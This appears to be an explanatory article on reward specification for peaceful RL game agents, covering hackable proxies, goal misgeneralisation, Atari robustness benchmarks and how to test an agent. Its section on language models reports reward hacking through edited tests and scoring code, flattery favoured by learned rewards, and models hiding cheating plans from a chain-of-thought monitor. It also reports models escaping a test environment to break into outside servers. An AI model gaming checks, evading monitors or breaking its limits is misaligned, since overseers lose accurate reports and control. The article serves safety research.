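The true reward ranks killing above waiting, but the written reward reverses that order. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though the same policy is best under both.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies that act at random fill the gaps between deterministic ones. Unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or one reward ranks them all equally, some pair of policies in those gaps is ranked in opposite orders. This is still true among only the policies that are close to optimal, or only those that rarely act at random, because these sets still contain enough neighbouring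 policies. But for a finite list of policies, such as the first three in the table, there is always a proxy that can't be hacked, ranks some policies above others and isn't equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. They say that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking in practice. They conclude that a designer should limit the policies available or the amount of optimisation, and check a trained policy before using it.

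*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking means the trained agent earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition the harsh penalty in the table is harmless, because walking round is the best policy under both that penalty and the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, its method of correcting a proxy yields rewards that aren't hackable.

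### Treating the written reward as evidence

If the written reward is probably wrong somewhere, the agent could treat it as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea. They assume that a designer tests rewards in some training environment and tends to choose one that leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

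The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could plausibly have led the designer to write this one.

Suppose the designer tested the guard example in a level with one guard, and the agent later meets a medic. The written reward has no term for medics. A true reward that subtracts 20 points for a medic's death would have led to the same behaviour in training as one that subtracts nothing, so the agent has no evidence for choosing between them. If it plans for the worst plausible case, it avoids killing the medic.

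Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target and keep off the grass. The training map had no lava, and the written reward didn't cover it. When lava appeared in the test map, a robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through it, while one that used the inferred rewards mostly avoided it. The inferred rewards helped even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. They worked less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

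Planning for the worst also makes the agent avoid good things it hasn't seen before. In one version, the agent tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain, which brings back the problem of standing still. The method needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates it considers, and the tests used only simple rewards that were weighted sums of features.

Inverse reward design also does little to correct mistakes that were already visible in training. If the medic had been in the original level and the designer had kept a reward under which he died, the agent would take this as evidence that his death was acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method in this way.

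### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too, and the reward is again a proxy. It may be a set of tests that a program has to pass, or another model's prediction of which answers people will approve of. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the second kind as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

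Here q is how acceptable the answer actually is, and s is another feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose α is 0.6, a plain answer has q = 0.8 and s = 0, and a flattering answer has q = 0.5 and s = 1. The plain answer gets a reward of 0.48 and the flattering one gets 0.70, so training favours the worse answer. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict approval well.

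Dharna and colleagues argue that models' broad knowledge of human behaviour hasn't removed reward hacking and can make it worse. In one of their cases, an agent learned Minecraft from videos of human players and was then rewarded for making particular items. It found a glitch that makes an item appear in the inventory without being made. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else, so it never progressed to better tools. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games didn't exploit the glitch.

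How often language models hack their rewards depends heavily on the task. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the first set the model could see the code that scored it, which probably explains most of the difference. Some models edited the tests or the scoring code, and others copied a stored answer. These rates are for 2025 models on particular tests. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases in their collection for being surprising, so it can't be used to estimate a newer rate.

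The problem persisted in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards during a test escaped their restricted environment. They broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and retrieved the solution to one of the test's problems.

Penalising reward hacking has had mixed results. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on a model that often wrote out its plan to cheat before cheating on programming tasks. They had a second model read this reasoning and penalised the first model whenever the reasoning contained such a plan. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it, the plans disappeared from the written reasoning while much of the cheating continued. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by writing something else.

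## Testing whether the agent has become peaceful

An agent that stands still kills nobody, so a count of kills can't show on its own whether training has worked. The designer should record at least four figures for every test episode: the number of harmful events, the game's original score, the new reward and the episode's length. In the guard example, with a kill costing a net 5 points, five agents would look like this:

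| Agent | Kills per episode | Original return | New return | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks round | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Shoots | 1 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Shoots in half its episodes | 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3 or 6 |
| Walks round, but gets lost in a quarter of its episodes | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6 or the time limit |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | The time limit |

The agent that shoots half the time and the agent that sometimes gets lost earn almost the same return under the new reward, although only the first kills anybody. A designer who looked only at this return would rate them about equally.

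It also helps to count the episodes in which the agent had somebody within range, because an agent that rarely meets a guard will have few kills whatever it has learned.

Researchers usually train several agents from different random starting points, called seeds, and average the results. An average kill count can hide whether any of the agents is peaceful. If two of three agents never kill and the third kills once in every episode, the average is 0.33 kills per episode, and the designer can keep a peaceful agent and discard the violent one. The average is about the same if each agent kills once in about a third of its episodes, but then there is no peaceful agent to keep.

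The usual way of averaging Atari scores is even less suitable. Blüml and colleagues and the JAXtari developers both report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This stops one lucky game from distorting the average score, but an agent that kills somebody in seven episodes out of 30 has an interquartile mean of zero kills. For harmful events, the designer needs the plain average and the share of episodes with at least one such event.

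The test result also depends on how the agent picks its actions. PPO learns a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw actions at random from those probabilities or always take the most likely one, which is called playing greedily. An agent that shoots the guard with probability 0.2 never shoots when it plays greedily if another action is more likely. Delfosse and colleagues used greedy agents in the JAXtari tests. A designer should test the agent in the mode it will later run in.

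### What zero kills proves

Suppose the agent kills nobody in 30 test episodes. If it really killed in 5% of episodes, it would still get through 30 without a kill about 21% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of independent episodes. For 30 episodes this gives 9.5%. A good approximation is 3/n, which gives 10%.

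Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. The designer needs 300 clean episodes to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since all 15 JAXtari games that Delfosse and colleagues timed can run at at least a million steps per second.

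Several things can make the true limit higher than 3/n:

- **Missed kills.** The same medical paper asks how thorough the search for side effects was. If a detector misses 28% of kills, 30 clean episodes allow a rate of about 14%.
- **Few opportunities.** If the agent met a guard in only 12 of the 30 episodes, it may still kill in up to 22% of such meetings.
- **Different conditions.** The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. Three hundred clean episodes spread evenly over ten maps give a limit of 1% overall but 10% for any one map.
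- **Few training runs.** Testing one agent 3,000 times says little about the next agent trained on the same reward. If three training runs all produce peaceful agents, up to 63% of future runs could still produce a violent one. Getting that below 10% takes 29 peaceful runs in a row.

The last limit matters most to anyone who wants to recommend a reward function to others, and the third matters most to anyone who wants to use a particular agent in new levels.

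### Scoring an agent on a reward it never trained on

A trained policy usually doesn't observe its reward. It receives the screen, or a list of objects, and returns an action. The reward influenced the policy during training, and after that the agent plays the same way whatever the reward function contains. (Exceptions include agents that keep learning, agents that receive their last reward as an input, and the zero-shot systems that take a description of the reward.)

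JAXtari's testing protocol doesn't allow for this. Researchers train an agent on the ordinary game and then test it, without more training, on versions with changed graphics, objects, dynamics or rewards. They measure the performance change:

PC = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

S is the agent's score in the ordinary game and R is a random player's score. S′ and R′ are the same scores in the modified version. A value of 0 means the agent did as well as before, and −100% means it did no better than a random player.

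If only the reward has changed, say by taking away c points for each kill, the agent behaves exactly as before and the formula reduces to

PC = −c(K − K₀) / |S − R|

where K is the agent's average number of kills and K₀ is the random player's. The result is a kill count in different units. In the guard example, assume that a random player kills nobody and scores nothing. The agent that shoots the guard then has a performance change of −10/13.1, or −76%. The agent that walks round him has a change of 0, which looks like excellent robustness. Neither has adapted to anything, and the designer could have worked out both figures from recordings of the ordinary game.

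The 2025 HackAtari study includes a River Raid variation that penalises shooting fuel depots, which normally earns points. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 7,972, and IMPALA's fell by 10,665. Each depot shot leaves the agent 100 points worse off than in the original game, so if the variation changes nothing else, PPO was shooting about 82 depots per game and IMPALA about 107. The drops are a useful measure of how often the agents shoot depots, but they aren't evidence that the agents can't learn to spare them, because neither agent was trained with the penalty.

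To find out whether an agent can adapt to a penalty, the designer has to train it on the new reward and then count its kills.

### Goals that matched the reward only in training

Even a perfect record in the training levels doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. In new situations it may competently pursue the wrong goal although the training reward was right, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

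The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Only the coin had earned a reward, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour.

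The paper separates this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. The same distinction applies to violence. A peaceful agent that gets caught in a new kind of trap has a different problem from one that crosses the level skilfully but shoots everyone in it.

Raw success rates can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained this small lead by avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A kill rate also needs to be compared with a baseline, because even an agent with no restraint will look peaceful in a new level that offers little reason to shoot.

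More varied training helps, and a little variety may be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere in the level at test time.

A related case is Pong, where the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks*, Delfosse and colleagues built agents that make decisions using a readable tree, and found one that positioned its paddle by the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to about the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the deep networks had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because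 they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

The Pong agents relied on the wrong cue, but unlike the CoinRun agent, they didn't do something else competently. Removing the opponent from the readable agents' inputs and retraining them fixed the problem, and they could then play with or without a visible opponent.

An agent that spares guards in training could still fail in two ways. It may have learned to take the left-hand corridor, which happened to lead round the guard in every training level. Or it may recognise guards by their blue uniforms, and shoot a guard who wears red.

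### The HackAtari study and JAXtari's results

In May 2025, Blüml and colleagues showed how widespread such problems are in Atari agents. They took agents trained on ordinary games and tested them on variations that should be no harder, with 30 episodes for each. They also recruited people online, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15.

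The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text mentions 30 variations, but the list contains 32, over 17 games. The human part covered 15 games with one variation each. It started with 160 people, and the paper gives the number remaining as 128 in some places and 134 in another. These inconsistencies don't change the main result.

Every algorithm performed much worse on the variations, but IMPALA still averaged more than expert human players. The readable agents from the Pong work had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. People got worse only on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

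The overall averages matter less here than four of the variations. In Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid, the variation removes the enemies or most of the shooting. In Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Each cell gives the score in the ordinary game and then in the variation:

| Player | Kangaroo, no dangers | Seaquest, no enemies | River Raid, restricted firing | Pong, lazy opponent |
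|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 → 19 | 5,916 → 268 | 14,030 → 757 | 19 → −15 |
| C51 | 7,456 → 6 | 123,623 → 0 | Not tested | 5 → −13 |
| PPO | 13,525 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 16,186 → 933 | 18 → −15 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 9 → 6 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 → 15 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 11,251 → 1,573 | 19 → −18 |
| M-DQN | 13,588 → 81 | 18,170 → 1,392 | 15,340 → 1,155 | 20 → −16 |
| People | 460 → 2,431 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 2,407 → 13,223 | −15 → −12 |

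(C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN.)

The deep agents found almost no way to score without violence, although people found one in every game. Some of the human gain may come from practice, because everyone played the variation last. But practice is unlikely to explain a score five times as high in River Raid, where even a random player did worse in the variation than in the ordinary game.

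Judging by these results, an agent trained on the ordinary score probably has no peaceful skills to fall back on. The results don't show whether an agent would avoid violence when it had the option, because violence wasn't possible in these variations.

The JAXtari results of October 2026 extend the test to more kinds of change. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three seeds, and tested each agent on the ready-made modifications for its game. Performance fell in most cases and rose in a few. On several games, swapping the images of objects alone made agents that learned from the screen fail, even though the gameplay was unchanged.

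The modifications for these games include penalties for killing, shooting and punching. A lower score under these penalties shows only that the agent used to do these things. Averaging these results with those from graphics changes mixes two quantities, so a measure of how brittle the agents are should leave out the reward changes. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting the categories separately, but their overall figures combine them.

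### Tests for a peaceful agent

A good test puts the agent in a situation it hasn't trained on, where violence is possible and would gain it something. Before running the test, the designer should calculate the best policy under the training reward. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether a killing comes from a misgeneralised goal or from a penalty that is too small.

Two other agents should play the same levels for comparison. One is trained on the original score and should kill often. If it doesn't, the levels give agents too little reason to kill to be a useful test. The other plays at random, which shows how many deaths happen by accident.

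One test is to give the guard a different uniform or put him in a different place. If the agent kills him, it has learned only to spare guards with a particular appearance or to follow a particular route. If it walks round him, its restraint covers at least this change. If it freezes, it may not know how to play the new level, in which case an agent trained on the original score will probably freeze too.

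**New weapons.** The designer can test the agent with a crossbow in place of the gun. If the agent kills the guard, it may have learned to avoid pressing one button rather than to avoid killing, or it may not know what a crossbow does. The designer can make the second explanation much less likely by letting the agent learn what the crossbow does to barrels during training, with no people around.

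**A blocked peaceful route.** This test walls off the long way round. Although a kill loses a net 5 points, shooting returns 3.1, compared with 0 for standing still. An agent that shoots is therefore following its training reward, and the penalty is too small for this map. If the penalty were 20 instead of 10, shooting would return −6.9. An agent that shot the guard then would be acting against its training reward, either from habit or because it had never learned what to do without the long route.

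Another test is to offer the agent a larger reward for violence, which has to be visible in the game. Raising the points for a kill in the code won't affect a trained agent, because it can't observe the change. Suppose the agent learned in training that chests are worth 10 points, and the test puts a chest where the agent can reach it only by killing the guard, one step after his death. Shooting now returns −5 + 9 + 8.1 = 12.1, which is more than twice the return for walking round. An agent that shoots is willing to kill if the reward is large enough. An agent that walks round may have a stronger aversion to killing than the reward required, or it may have missed the chest. A further test with a chest on open ground would distinguish between these explanations.

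The designer can also continue training with a larger reward for kills and measure how many steps pass before the agent starts shooting. If the agent takes as long as one new to the game, the earlier training left some resistance. If it starts shooting almost at once, the restraint was easy to undo. A slow change might also mean that the agent has stopped exploring, so the designer can run the same check with a harmless new reward, such as points for touching a wall.

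For a limit of 1%, each test needs about 300 clean episodes. The test levels also have to stay out of training. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could overfit to HackAtari's own variations if the benchmark became popular. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the agent passes the same four tests would have this problem much sooner.

### Is the reward the agent's goal?

The calculations for the blocked route and the chest treat the agent as a reward maximiser, meaning that it works out which policy gets the most reward, or behaves as if it had. People disagree about whether training produces such agents.

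In an essay of July 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that it generally doesn't. On this view, reward is a mechanism that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and nothing in that mechanism makes the reward itself into something the agent pursues. The simplest learning rule of PPO's family shows what Turner means:

θ ← θ + η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

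Here θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and η is the step size. The advantage, A, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. If the agent walks round the guard and does better than expected, the update makes those moves more likely in similar situations. The reward affects the update only through A, so the network doesn't need to represent the reward.

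In the guard example, the network might learn something like "turn left at the guard", "avoid deaths" or "do whatever raises the reward". All three rules produce the same moves in training and receive the same updates.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Its network doesn't need to contain an explicit idea of reward.

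The main reply to this argument, reported in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, is the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that plan. A program that predicts the results of its moves and searches for the sequence with the highest total reward is built to pursue reward, and its behaviour changes as soon as someone changes that reward. The agent with successor features in the guard example does much the same when it receives new weights. Turner added a note in September 2023 limiting the essay to algorithms such as PPO, which learn a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

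That greatly narrows the disagreement about Atari agents, most of which don't plan. It remains open for more capable systems, which may learn to plan even if their training algorithm does no planning.

The experiments fit Turner's description fairly well for small agents. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever given it reward. The small language models trained on utilitarian rewards kept cooperating in a game where joint defection would have earned more of that reward. But someone who thinks of agents as maximisers can answer that these agents were wrong about what earned reward, an understandable mistake when training never separated it from what they pursued. The Kangaroo agents that score nothing without monkeys are even weaker evidence, because a maximiser that had never learned to climb would also score nothing.

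Reward hacking doesn't settle the question either. The agents that put a bucket over their heads to make the tomatoes look watered had earned reward for doing so in training, and both sides would expect them to carry on. A language model that edits its tests may have learned that editing tests works, without valuing the reward for its own sake. The models that wrote out plans to cheat in 2025 are harder to describe as collections of habits, since they were reasoning about how to pass the check. But passing a check is a different goal from maximising a reward signal, and telling them apart would take a test in which a model could do one without the other.

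The two views call for different precautions. If the agent maximises reward, the penalty has to be large enough in every level it will meet, including levels with a blocked route or a chest. If it has learned habits, its behaviour after training depends less on the size of the penalty and more on how varied the training levels were. The designer can prepare for both by making the penalty large enough for the level where violence would gain the most reward, and by changing the guard's position, appearance and weapons between training episodes. JAXtari makes these changes easy.
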